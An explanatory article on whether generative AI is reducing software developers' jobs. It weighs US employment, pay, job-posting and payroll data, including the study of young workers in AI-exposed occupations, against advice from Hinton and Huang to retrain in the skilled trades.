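# AI and software engineers' jobs: the evidence, and the case for retraining in the trades

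## Software jobs, AI exposure and the argument for retraining

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and software firms have since come to commonly use AI tools that write and correct code. These tools suit programming because code is text and a programmer can check much of the output by running it. As the tools improved, some people began to advise young people, and programmers in particular, to train for the skilled trades, which are manual occupations that people learn largely on the job, such as electrician, plumber, welder and heating technician.

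Young Americans have become more worried about AI and work. In a Pew Research Center poll released in August 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent in 2024, according to Yoder (2026) in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*. Yoder found little research on how many of them act on this worry. The people reporters interview have mixed motives. In AFP's *Job Forever* (2026), a New Yorker who left college after three years and enrolled in an electrician's course said he left because he wanted a break and missed the city. Hsu (2026), in *She went to college to become a social worker*, describes college graduates entering trade apprenticeships, some of them for job security.

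### Who gives the advice

The best-known version of the argument for retraining in the trades comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In the 16 June 2025 episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, the host, Steven Bartlett, asked what career advice he would give people in a world of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at almost everything). Hinton replied that it would be "a long time before [AI is] as good at physical manipulation as us", and so "a good bet would be to be a plumber", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. Near the end, Bartlett asked what he would tell his own children if they had no money. Hinton gave the same answer and said he wasn't joking.

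Hinton expects AI to take over what he calls mundane intellectual labour, often by letting one person with an AI assistant do the work of several. His niece, for example, answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now a chatbot drafts the reply and she checks it, which takes five minutes, so the service needs a fifth as many people to answer the same number of letters. He makes an exception for work where greater efficiency leads people to want much more of the product, as he thinks they would with health care, but he doubts that most jobs are like that. The effect on programmers' jobs therefore depends heavily on whether people would want much more software if it took less work to produce.

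Hinton's advice also has a time limit, which people who repeat it tend to leave out. In the same interview he guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, and he expects it to be better than people at everything. Someone who is 25 in 2026 would then be between 34 and 44. Fortune (2025) quoted Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, responding to the advice to become a plumber. Bengio said physical jobs will take longer to automate, but companies collect data from the robots they deploy, and "eventually, it's going to happen".

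Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also promotes the trades, but because he expects a construction boom. In September 2025 he told Channel 4 News in Britain that "hundreds of thousands" of electricians, plumbers and carpenters would be needed to build AI factories, his term for data centres (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he spoke of six-figure salaries for people building chip plants and data centres, and added, "You don't need to have a PhD in computer science to do so" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO says AI boom will create 'six-figure' construction jobs*).

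None of this requires programmers to lose their jobs, and Huang thinks AI likely won't destroy jobs, according to *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, NVIDIA's account of the Davos session. His most quoted line on the trades, "This is your time", comes from a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 10 May 2026. Bove (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s message to electricians and plumbers*, presented it as a message to tradespeople, which is fair to the line itself. But Huang was speaking at a ceremony where Carnegie Mellon University (2026) conferred more than 5,800 degrees. According to Leib (2026), in *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution*, Nvidia's write-up of the speech, he told the graduates that AI automates tasks but elevates workers. He urged them to engage deeply with it and did not tell them to become plumbers.

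Huang has a commercial interest here too. Nvidia's chips go into the buildings that the electricians would wire, and Fore reports that in August 2026 the company committed up to $105 billion towards an OpenAI data centre in Piketon, Ohio. He may still be right about a shortage of electricians, but his interest is a reason to discount his more dramatic numbers. He told Channel 4, for example, that the skilled workforce would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year", which would multiply it by 32 over five years.

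Others with money in the construction boom make the same case. Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, predicted a "huge boom in blue-collar employment certainly over the next five years". Blackstone owns QTS, a data-centre company that expected the number of workers on its sites to grow from roughly 10,000 to 40,000 by the end of 2026. BlackRock, Carhartt, Ford and Google have formed an alliance to expand trades training. Journalists have also taken up the theme. In October 2026, *The Atlantic* ran an article by Annie Lowrey under the headline "Time to Consider Becoming a Bricklayer". Angelo (2026), in *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K*, reported on a chief executive who thinks laid-off tech workers are overlooking a trade with pay of $300,000 and 81,000 openings a year.

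Schwab Wangers (2026), in *We Can’t Weld Our Way Out of This*, argues that "learn a trade" ignores the financial and emotional cost of changing careers in mid-life, and that displaced workers need support well beyond a course. Alter (2026), in *In the age of AI*, answers Lowrey's headline by pointing out that bricklaying is hard on the body. He cites a study that found 105 over-exertion injuries causing days off work per 10,000 full-time masonry workers, compared with 69 in construction as a whole. In *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’* (Fore, 2026), even promoters of the trades hedge, though the Ford and Carhartt leaders in the article expect AI to assist manual workers rather than replace them.

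### Five claims

Hinton and Huang reach similar advice from premises that partly conflict. For a programmer who is thinking of following it, the full case needs five claims:

1. Demand for software developers is falling.
2. AI is a lasting cause of the fall.
3. Trade work will stay hard to automate.
4. The trades pay enough and have room for newcomers.
5. Retraining works for the person concerned.

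Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Employment might be growing more slowly rather than shrinking, or the losses might fall almost entirely on beginners, which would give an experienced developer much less reason to move. Employment might be falling for reasons that have little to do with AI. Yoder notes that some economists ask whether companies that blame layoffs on AI are actually cutting people they over-hired during the pandemic. If so, the layoffs could stop once that correction ends. Trade work might be easier to automate than Hinton expects. It might also stay safe from automation but pay a 35-year-old trainee too little to cover a mortgage, or boom only while data centres are being built. Gray's forecast covers five years, and the trainee may have thirty years left to work. The last claim is about an individual, so good average results for retraining would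 not settle it for someone with a bad back or no training place within driving distance.

If each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be only about 33 percent (0.8^5 ≈ 0.328). The claims are not really independent, though, and one of the links between them weakens the case for retraining. More capable AI strengthens the first two claims but weakens the third, because better AI also makes for better robots. Bengio makes a version of this argument in his reply to Hinton. The case for switching is strongest if AI becomes very good at coding but remains poor at plumbing for a couple of decades.

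The sections that follow test the claims in this order.

### Developers, programmers and the main data sources

US statistics divide the people who make software into several occupations, including software developers and computer programmers. Developers design and build software, while programmers mainly write and test code to someone else's design. Most people with the job title "software engineer" count as developers. Programmers' work is closer to what AI tools do best, so their numbers could fall steeply while developers' numbers hold steady, and a headline about "coders" could be accurate about either group.

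Four American data sources supply most of the evidence.

| Source | What it holds | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | Monthly pay records for millions of workers at firms that use ADP, a payroll company | Covers only ADP's client firms |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | A monthly government survey of households, with each worker's age and occupation | Few young developers in any one month, so the figures are noisy |
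| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | A government survey of employers, with jobs and wages for each occupation | No breakdown by age |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Government counts of employment, hires, separations and new hires' earnings, by industry, state and age | Records industries, not occupations |

Separations in the last row means all departures from jobs, whether workers quit, are laid off or are dismissed.

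No single source gives a complete view of young developers, so researchers combine them. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the CPS to follow occupations, the QWI to follow hiring and departures, and the OEWS for the mix of occupations in each industry. The combined data still have gaps; for example, the CPS has no figures for October 2025.

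### How an exposure score works

Most of the studies in this field sort jobs by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or do. The standard score comes from Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, who published *GPTs are GPTs* in the journal *Science* in 2024. They started from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation and asked of every task whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A task gets full weight if the model could do this on its own, half weight if someone would first have to build additional software around the model, and zero otherwise. In the simplest case, where all tasks count equally, the score is

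exposure = (directly exposed tasks + 0.5 × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

In a hypothetical job with ten tasks, four are directly exposed, such as writing a short function or drafting its documentation. Two, such as tracing a fault through a company's private code, need extra software to give the model access to the code. The other four, which might include finding out what a client wants, are not exposed. The score is (4 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

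In this example, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a saving of 30 percent of the working week, not the loss of half the job. Suppose each of the ten tasks takes four hours of a 40-hour week. Halving the time spent on the four directly exposed tasks saves eight hours, and halving the time spent on the two software-dependent tasks, once the software exists, saves four more. The true saving could be larger than these 12 hours because "at least half" is a minimum. The half weight given to software-dependent tasks is also a convention. Leaving those two tasks out would lower the score to 0.4, and counting them in full would raise it to 0.6. A job in which all ten tasks needed extra software would also score 0.5.

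Time saved also does not translate directly into jobs lost. Hinton's niece and the health-care workers in his example could have the same exposure score and opposite job prospects. Chandar (2026), a Stanford economist who works with the ADP records, warns in the slides *AI and Labor Market Trends* that exposure does not equal displacement. The warning appears beside a ranking of occupations by exposure. Computer programmers and web developers are among the most exposed, along with proofreaders and court reporters, while power-line installers and excavator operators are among the least.

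Researchers usually divide occupations into fifths by score and compare the top fifth with the rest or with the bottom fifth. The QWI doesn't record occupations, so Meng and Chen give each industry the average score of its workers. An industry with 60 percent of its workers in occupations scoring 0.5 and 40 percent in occupations scoring 0.1 would score 0.34. A receptionist at a software company therefore counts as working in an exposed industry, while a developer at a hospital may not.

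The Eloundou score measures what AI could do in theory, while a newer kind of score, observed exposure, measures what people use AI for. The AI company Anthropic builds one from conversations with its Claude models. A task counts only if Eloundou's classification marks it as feasible and the conversations show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Use that fully automates the task gets full weight, use that helps a person do it gets half, and the score also accounts for how much working time each task takes. In the invented job, six of the ten tasks are feasible. If all ten took equal time and people used Claude to automate two of the six fully and to help with a third, observed exposure would be 2.5 ÷ 10, or 0.25. The two scores are not interchangeable, because a half weight means "needs extra software" in the Eloundou score and "assists a person" in observed exposure. Meng and Chen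 point out that they are not independent either, because the observed score uses Eloundou's classification as a filter. Getting the same result with both scores is therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem.

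## How many software jobs there are and what they pay

The case for retraining begins with the claim that demand for software developers is falling. Falling demand should show up in employment, pay and job openings, but the American figures are mixed. In 2025 more people worked as developers than before the pandemic, and their pay was roughly keeping up with prices. But employers were advertising less than a third as many software jobs as in early 2022.

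### Employment

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts 1,717,800 developer jobs in 2025 in its handbook page *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Its two big surveys give different totals. The survey of employers (OEWS) gives 1,687,890 for May 2025, according to *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), while the survey of households (CPS) gives an average of 2,254,000 over the year. The OEWS leaves out the self-employed, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. People and their employers also describe the same jobs differently.

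Anyone measuring change therefore has to use a single survey. The number of developers rose within each survey, but comparing the CPS count for 2019 with the OEWS figure for 2025 would suggest a loss of 127,000 jobs. The CPS count, from *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, was 1,815,000.

| Survey and occupation | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
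|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, developers | 1,815,000 (2019) | 2,254,000 (2025) | +24% |
| CPS, programmers | 454,000 (2019) | 381,000 (2025) | −16% |
| OEWS, developers | 1,654,440 (May 2024) | 1,687,890 (May 2025) | +2% |
| OEWS, programmers | 109,870 (May 2024) | 92,230 (May 2025) | −16% |

The May 2024 counts come from *Software Developers salary* and *Computer Programmers salary*, two web pages that repost the OEWS data. The number of programmers fell by 16 percent in both surveys, but the match is a coincidence, since the fall took six years in the CPS and one in the OEWS. Total US employment in the CPS grew by about 4 percent between 2019 and 2025, so developer employment grew much faster than employment overall.

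The 2019 and 2025 CPS figures aren't perfectly comparable. The 2019 category had a longer name, "software developers, applications and systems software", and the Bureau has since redrawn some neighbouring categories. Web developers, for example, seem to drop from 193,000 to 66,000, but the 2025 table has a new line for web and digital interface designers, with 69,000 people. The 2025 averages also cover only 11 months. These differences are probably too small to account for a gain of 439,000 developers.

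Single-year changes are less reliable. *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives the annual number of full-time programmers in the CPS, the household survey. The count was 425,000 in 2019, 422,000 in 2022 and 325,000 in 2024, before rising to 352,000 in 2025. That last change is an 8 percent increase, while the employer survey showed a 16 percent fall over roughly the same period.

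### How retitling can look like a collapse

In the handbook, developers design software and programmers write the code, though the Bureau adds that some developers also write code. A company can therefore move people from one occupation to the other without changing their work much. If a firm renames its programmers "software engineers" and gives them a little design work, the statistics will show fewer programmers and more developers, even though nobody has lost a job.

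The percentage fall in programmers looks large because the occupation is small. The OEWS count of programmers dropped by 17,640, or 16 percent, between May 2024 and May 2025. If employers had retitled all of those people as software developers, the number of developers would have risen by about 1 percent. It rose by 33,450. Retitling between the two occupations does not change their combined count, which rose by 0.9 percent, from 1,764,310 to 1,780,120.

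The shift from programmer to developer as a job title is also much older than generative AI. The number of full-time programmers fell 38 percent, from 689,000 in 2000 to 425,000 in 2019, while the number of full-time developers rose from 707,000 to 1,714,000, according to another FRED series. A fall in the number of programmers after 2022 continues this long decline, so AI could explain at most the part that exceeds the earlier trend.

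Data USA's *Computer programmers*, which draws on census data, shows the number of programmers falling from 427,639 in 2018 to 297,506 in 2024. The page labels this "average annual growth" of −30.4 percent, but 30.4 percent is the total fall over six years. An annual fall of that size would have left about 49,000 programmers. Data USA's *Software developers* shows the number of developers rising by 76 percent over the same years, from 1,148,560 to 2,019,249. That increase is probably overstated. The 2018 figure is about 460,000 lower than the CPS count of full-time developers for that year, so some of the growth may come from how the census coded people's jobs.

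These annual totals don't track individuals, so they are the same whether an employer changes a programmer's title to developer or lays her off while another firm hires a developer. The combined count is the better guide to overall demand, but it wouldn't show the loss to someone who has spent twenty years writing code to other people's designs and can't get hired to do anything else.

The CPS counts about four times as many programmers as the OEWS, 381,000 against 92,230, perhaps because many people whom employers list as developers call themselves programmers in a household survey. But the CPS counts fewer software testers than the OEWS, 72,000 against 186,740.

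### Pay

The median developer, with half of developers earning more and half less, earned $133,080 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and $135,980 in May 2025. The rise in nominal terms, before allowing for inflation, was

(135,980 − 133,080) ÷ 133,080 = 2.2 percent

The Consumer Price Index rose 2.4 percent over the same twelve months, so the median developer's pay bought about 0.2 percent less than a year earlier, a loss of roughly $300. Median pay for all US jobs rose 3.0 percent, from $49,500 to $50,980.

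This is weak evidence about that one year because the May 2025 figures include answers from as far back as November 2022. The Bureau surveys a new panel of about 187,000 workplaces every six months and pools six panels for each estimate, so four of the panels in the May 2025 figures were also in the May 2024 figures. The Bureau adjusts the older wages to the current date with factors estimated from the survey, and uses answers from similar workplaces to fill in for those that did not respond. A sudden change in developers' pay in early 2025 would show up fully only after several more panels. Orbyt, a jobs site, notes beside its own salary figures that the Bureau does not encourage people to use the OEWS as a time series.

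Pay estimates three years apart share no survey panels, so they are safer to compare than estimates closer together. Mean developer pay was $132,930 in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), and $148,100 in May 2025. It rose 11.4 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for all occupations, while consumer prices rose about 10 percent. Developers' average pay therefore grew by about 1 percent in real terms over the three years. That is much slower than in the boom years, but pay would normally have done worse if demand had collapsed.

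Programmers have done worse. Their median pay rose 16 percent between May 2019 and May 2025, from $86,550 to $100,390, while pay in the typical occupation rose 24.5 percent, according to calculations by Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's wage data. Prices rose by about a quarter, so the median programmer's pay bought 7 or 8 percent less. Retitling could explain part of this decline too. If employers tend to give their better-paid programmers new titles, that lowers the median for those who remain, even if no one takes a pay cut.

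The CPS is no better for tracking pay in such a small occupation. Median weekly earnings of full-time programmers fell 3 percent from $1,889 in 2023 to $1,836 in 2024, then rose 11 percent to $2,043 in 2025, according to FRED. These swings are more likely to be noise than changes in the market.

In May 2025 the lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670. Median pay was $164,550 at software publishers and $132,050 in computer systems design and related services, the industry that employs the most developers. The OEWS does not record pay by seniority. These figures are only a rough substitute, because a senior developer at a small contractor may earn less than a beginner at a big software publisher.

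The OEWS also leaves out some of the pay that matters most at large technology firms. It covers salary, commissions and production bonuses but excludes other bonuses, and its definition of wages does not list company shares. A developer might earn a $180,000 salary, a $25,000 year-end bonus and $60,000 a year in shares. If her employer halves the share award, her pay falls by $30,000, or 11 percent, but the OEWS records $180,000 in both years. Total pay at the top of the profession could therefore have moved quite differently from the official median, in either direction.

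### Job postings

Job postings react faster than employment or pay. The job-search site Indeed publishes a daily, seasonally adjusted index of them, with the level on 1 February 2020 set to 100. US software postings peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times the pre-pandemic level, according to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás 2026), a personal blog post that uses Indeed's data up to 9 October 2026. Postings had already fallen 39 percent from that peak when OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later. The 2025 and 2026 readings below are from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*.

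| Date | Index of US software postings |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 (peak) | about 230 |
| 30 November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | about 140 |
| 7 February 2025 | 66 |
| 5 December 2025 | 67 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72 |

Software job postings rose and then fell more than postings in other occupations. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) found that in February 2025 software postings were about 35 percent below their level of five years earlier, marketing was down 19 percent, and banking and finance were down 7 percent, while postings for all jobs were up 10 percent.

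Software postings then began to recover while the rest of the market weakened. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, reported in July 2026 that software postings had risen by almost 15 percent since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code, while total postings had fallen by 7 percent. Software's share of postings was also rising in most of the large economies that Hiring Lab studied, though not in Germany or France. Pallás, with three more months of data, puts the rise in US software postings at 28 percent since May 2025.

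These gains start from a very low base. On Pallás's rounded figures, the index bottomed out near 60 and was probably in the high 70s by October 2026, so software postings had regained only about a tenth of what they lost after the peak. Depending on the starting date, the same series shows a 28 percent rise or a fall of two thirds.

The recovery is also concentrated in senior and AI jobs. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent, with some overlap. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 more than 47 percent of Indeed's software postings mentioned AI somewhere. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) described year-over-year growth in advertised software wages as "volatile, but trending up" through December 2025.

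### Growth or a stall in late 2026

By November 2026 some trackers had stopped showing growth. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, used counts of openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide. Engineering openings had grown by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but by only 2.5 percent over the past year, and were below their March level. In the spring, HR Reporter's *How is AI killing jobs* had cited a count of more than 67,000 software engineering openings, up about 30 percent since the start of the year. If the two counts cover similar companies, most of that increase must have since been lost.

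Rachitsky and Pallás disagree partly because they measure different things. Indeed's index covers US advertisements from all kinds of employers, including banks and manufacturers, and Pallás measures from the low point of May 2025. Rachitsky's figures cover openings worldwide but only at tech companies, and most American developers work elsewhere; software publishers employ about 10 percent of them. Demand could be levelling off at tech companies while other employers are still catching up, or both series could be heading for the same plateau, with tech companies reaching it first. Indeed's data, which run to early October, don't show which is happening.

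### Why postings are not hires

Job openings and hires can move in opposite directions, because a company can fill ten posts from one advertisement or advertise a post and never fill it. Pallás cites an estimate by Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, that 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform were "ghost jobs", advertised but never filled. In Rachitsky's data, engineering openings rose by 44 percent after January 2024 while hiring fell by 17 percent. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired in 2022, the peak year. Hiring has fallen every year since 2022.

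Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to hire. That may be true, but the openings are counted worldwide and the hires only in the United States, so a growing share of the openings may be abroad. Ghost jobs and choosier employers would also produce a gap between openings and hires. The hiring data stop in April 2026, so they can't confirm a stall that appeared in the autumn.

Employment grows when hires exceed separations, so hiring can fall a long way while employment hardly moves. A firm with 1,000 developers, of whom 150 leave each year, grows by 5 percent if it hires 200 and shrinks by 5 percent if it hires 100. Halving its hiring leaves its workforce only about a tenth smaller than it would have been. If fewer people quit because there are fewer jobs to move to, employment may not fall at all.

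Software job postings in the United States fell by around 70 percent from their peak, while employment in computer systems design and related services fell by 5 percent, from 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026, as Pallás reports. That industry includes receptionists and salespeople and employs only 29 percent of developers, so its employment total is an imperfect measure of how many developers have jobs. Still, the evidence is consistent with most developers having kept their jobs while new ones became much harder to get. This is a weak argument for developers with secure jobs to leave the profession, but the fall in hiring matters more than the total number of developers to someone who has just lost a job or never had one.

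### What the totals hide

In 2025 the unemployment rate was 3.3 percent for developers and 2.2 percent for programmers, compared with 4.3 percent for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. The rate for web developers was 10.6 percent, though that is only about 8,000 people out of 74,000. The survey counts people as unemployed developers only if they are out of work and their last job was as a developer. It therefore leaves out developers who gave up and took jobs driving delivery vans, and computer science graduates who have never found a developer job.

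Total employment can also rise while jobs for beginners decline. An employer with 1,000 developers, 100 of them under 26, might let the younger group shrink to 80 over two years and add 40 older developers. Its total would grow by 2 percent, and its median pay would probably rise because the new people are more experienced, but it would have a fifth fewer jobs for young developers. Neither the OEWS nor the CPS can measure this shift well, but payroll records can.

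## Employment of young workers in software and other exposed jobs

The household survey is too small to follow young developers. In any month since 2021 the CPS has included between 23 and 48 developers aged 22 to 25, so its estimates for the group often jump by 20 percent or more from one month to the next. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP instead. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground to detect gas: the researchers suspect that AI may affect young workers first. They revised the study in August 2026, with data up to June 2026, and now report six facts:

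1. AI has not visibly displaced workers across the whole economy.
2. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen well behind that of their peers in other jobs, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.
3. The gap has kept widening.
4. It comes mainly from less hiring, not from more separations.
5. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.
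6. Employers have adjusted the number of workers more than their base pay.

The researchers present these findings as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release, and the overall gap shrinks when they account for education.

### The payroll sample

ADP runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The study includes only full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Using a fixed set of firms keeps companies joining or leaving ADP from being counted as hiring or firing. But the sample contains no firms founded after January 2021 and very few with under ten employees, so it misses young developers hired by recent start-ups.

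ADP assigns more than 7,000 standard job titles to occupations. The researchers rank the occupations by their Eloundou exposure score and divide them into fifths, each with a similar number of occupations rather than workers. The shares below come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses a closely related sample of 25,000 firms.

| Fifth of occupations | Share of workers, November 2022 | Examples |
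|---|---|---|
| Least exposed | 6.4% | Plumbers, construction labourers, cleaners |
| Second | 13.7% | Electricians, welders, heating mechanics, nursing assistants |
| Third | 13.9% | Registered nurses, truck drivers, shop assistants |
| Fourth | 27.7% | Lawyers, graphic designers, sales managers |
| Most exposed | 38.3% | Software developers, computer programmers, accountants, customer service staff |

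The main result compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three. The jobs counted as "exposed" make up about two thirds of all jobs in the sample. The comparison group includes the skilled trades, but also nurses, cleaners and warehouse workers, so its growth doesn't measure demand for electricians.

Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of workers. Where possible, the researchers fill the gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, failing that, the next one recorded. With both kinds of filling, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 12 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. The drop was 8 percent with no filling and 7 percent with filling from past records only. Employment in the least exposed fifths grew in all three versions, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

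### The kept-pace gap

Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 4 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the sample in November 2022, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

Among these early-career workers, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11 percent, while employment in the other three rose about 10 percent. The kept-pace gap measures how far the exposed jobs stand below where they would be if they had also grown 10 percent:

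0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, which is a gap of 19 percent

Suppose there were 100,000 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022. If these jobs had kept pace with the others, there would now be 110,000 workers, but there are 89,000. The shortfall is 21,000, or 19 percent of 110,000. Of that, 11,000 is a fall in employment and 10,000 is growth that did not happen. A 19 percent gap could arise with no fall at all if exposed jobs had stayed level while the others grew by 23 percent. The 19 percent is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs, because much of it is missing growth and, according to the hiring data, few of the losses are dismissals.

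At the start, about 57 percent of employed 22-to-25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed fifths of jobs. Employment in those jobs fell 11 percent, which lowered the group's total employment by about 6 points. Growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4 points, leaving the total about 2 percent lower. Employment grew in every older age group.

The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth at each age, in a smaller sample of firms whose records go back to 2018. The ranges in the table are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

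| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed, percentage points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −11 to +2 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −7 to +4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −6 to +6 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −3 to +9 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −7 to +5 |

Only the youngest group shows a clear gap between these two fifths. There is weaker evidence of a gap for people aged 26 to 30, whose employment grew 6.4 points less in the second most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, a statistically significant difference. For 40-year-olds, the payroll data show no sign that jobs in exposed occupations have become scarcer relative to other jobs.

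Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds rose in about 30 percent of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60 percent of the least exposed. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, their employment fell about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South.

### Why earlier versions reported 13 and 16 percent

The first versions of the study gave lower headline figures of 13 percent, with data to July 2025, and 16 percent, with data to September 2025. The researchers changed their method, so 13, 16 and 19 percent do not form a single series. Measured by the kept-pace gap, the figure rose from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later.

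The older method compared exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm. If a bank loses business and cuts its young programmers and its young cleaners by 20 percent each, this method finds no gap. The kept-pace measure pools all firms, so if the bank employs many more programmers than cleaners, its cuts add to the gap. The within-firm method removes shocks that hit a whole company, which is useful when studying AI, but it depends on choices about the statistical model and which firms to include. The researchers say they now prefer the kept-pace measure, which is simpler, because it needs no such choices.

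The change also matters because the within-firm results have become weaker. With the least restrictive choice of firms, the current data show a relative decline of about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and about 11 percent for the next. When the researchers applied the first version's rules to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for the next fifth held up. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute the difference to improvements in their data processing and write that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The 19 percent figure accurately describes what happened in the sample, but it is not a more reliable update of the earlier 13 percent.

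### Software developers by age

Software development is one of the largest occupations in the most exposed fifth, and its age pattern is similar. In the 21 October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard*, employment since November 2022 had fallen a lot for developers aged 22 to 25 and modestly for the next-youngest groups, but had grown for older developers. This would explain how the total number of developers in the government surveys could rise while beginners struggled to find work.

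A widely repeated figure is that employment of young developers has fallen by nearly 20 percent. It comes from the first version of the payroll study and looks almost the same as the new headline of 19 percent, but the two measure different things:

| | Nearly 20 percent | 19 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers aged 22 to 25 | Workers aged 22 to 25 in all occupations in the two most exposed fifths |
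| Period | From the late-2022 peak to July 2025 | November 2022 to June 2026 |
| What it measures | A fall in employment | A shortfall against less exposed jobs |

Employment of young developers fell 20 percent, considerably more than the comparable 11 percent fall for young workers across all exposed jobs. If employment elsewhere grew 10 percent, a 20 percent fall would leave young developers' employment 27 percent lower than if it had kept pace.

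The pattern extends beyond software. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths for 22-to-25-year-olds barely changed, from 19.3 to 19.0 points in the sample of firms with records since 2021. The age pattern among customer service representatives is much like that among developers. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, the youngest workers have gained the most.

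The researchers found little difference across occupations in base pay growth by age or exposure to AI. Young developers were a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. The faster growth may not be good news for beginners. The researchers suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid engineers, which raises the average for those who remain. If a company employs four young developers on $70,000, $70,000, $100,000 and $120,000, the average is $90,000. If it stops filling one of the $70,000 jobs, the average rises to about $96,700 without anyone getting a raise. Alternatively, fewer young people may have been available for these jobs, which would both raise starting pay and reduce hiring.

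The pay records also cover only base salary, so, like the OEWS, they would miss a cut in year-end bonuses or company shares. Wages tend to adjust slowly, and the researchers note that this may be why employment has changed first.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment of young workers can fall because firms dismiss more people or because they hire fewer. The researchers counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from one. Both rates have fallen since 2022, at all ages and all levels of exposure. A wave of dismissals would have raised young workers' separations in the most exposed fifth, but these fell at least as much as in the least exposed fifth, so the gap between the two groups came from hiring.

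An age band such as 22 to 25 can shrink quickly when hiring slows, even without layoffs, because people keep growing out of it. For example, a company with 100 developers in the band might have 25 turn 26 and another 15 leave each year, so it must hire 40 to keep the band the same size. If it hires only 32 one year, and only 12 leave because there are fewer jobs to move to, it ends the year with 95 young developers. The band has shrunk by 5 percent, although the company dismissed nobody and fewer people left.

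The fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds therefore comes from comparing two different sets of people. Most of those aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT came out. The workers who already had exposed jobs then have since moved into older age bands, where employment has held up much better. So a developer who was hired before 2023 is in a quite different position from a 2026 graduate who may be only four years younger.

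A 2026 California Policy Lab study of unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in California in jobs exposed to AI.

### Automation, and knowledge that is written down

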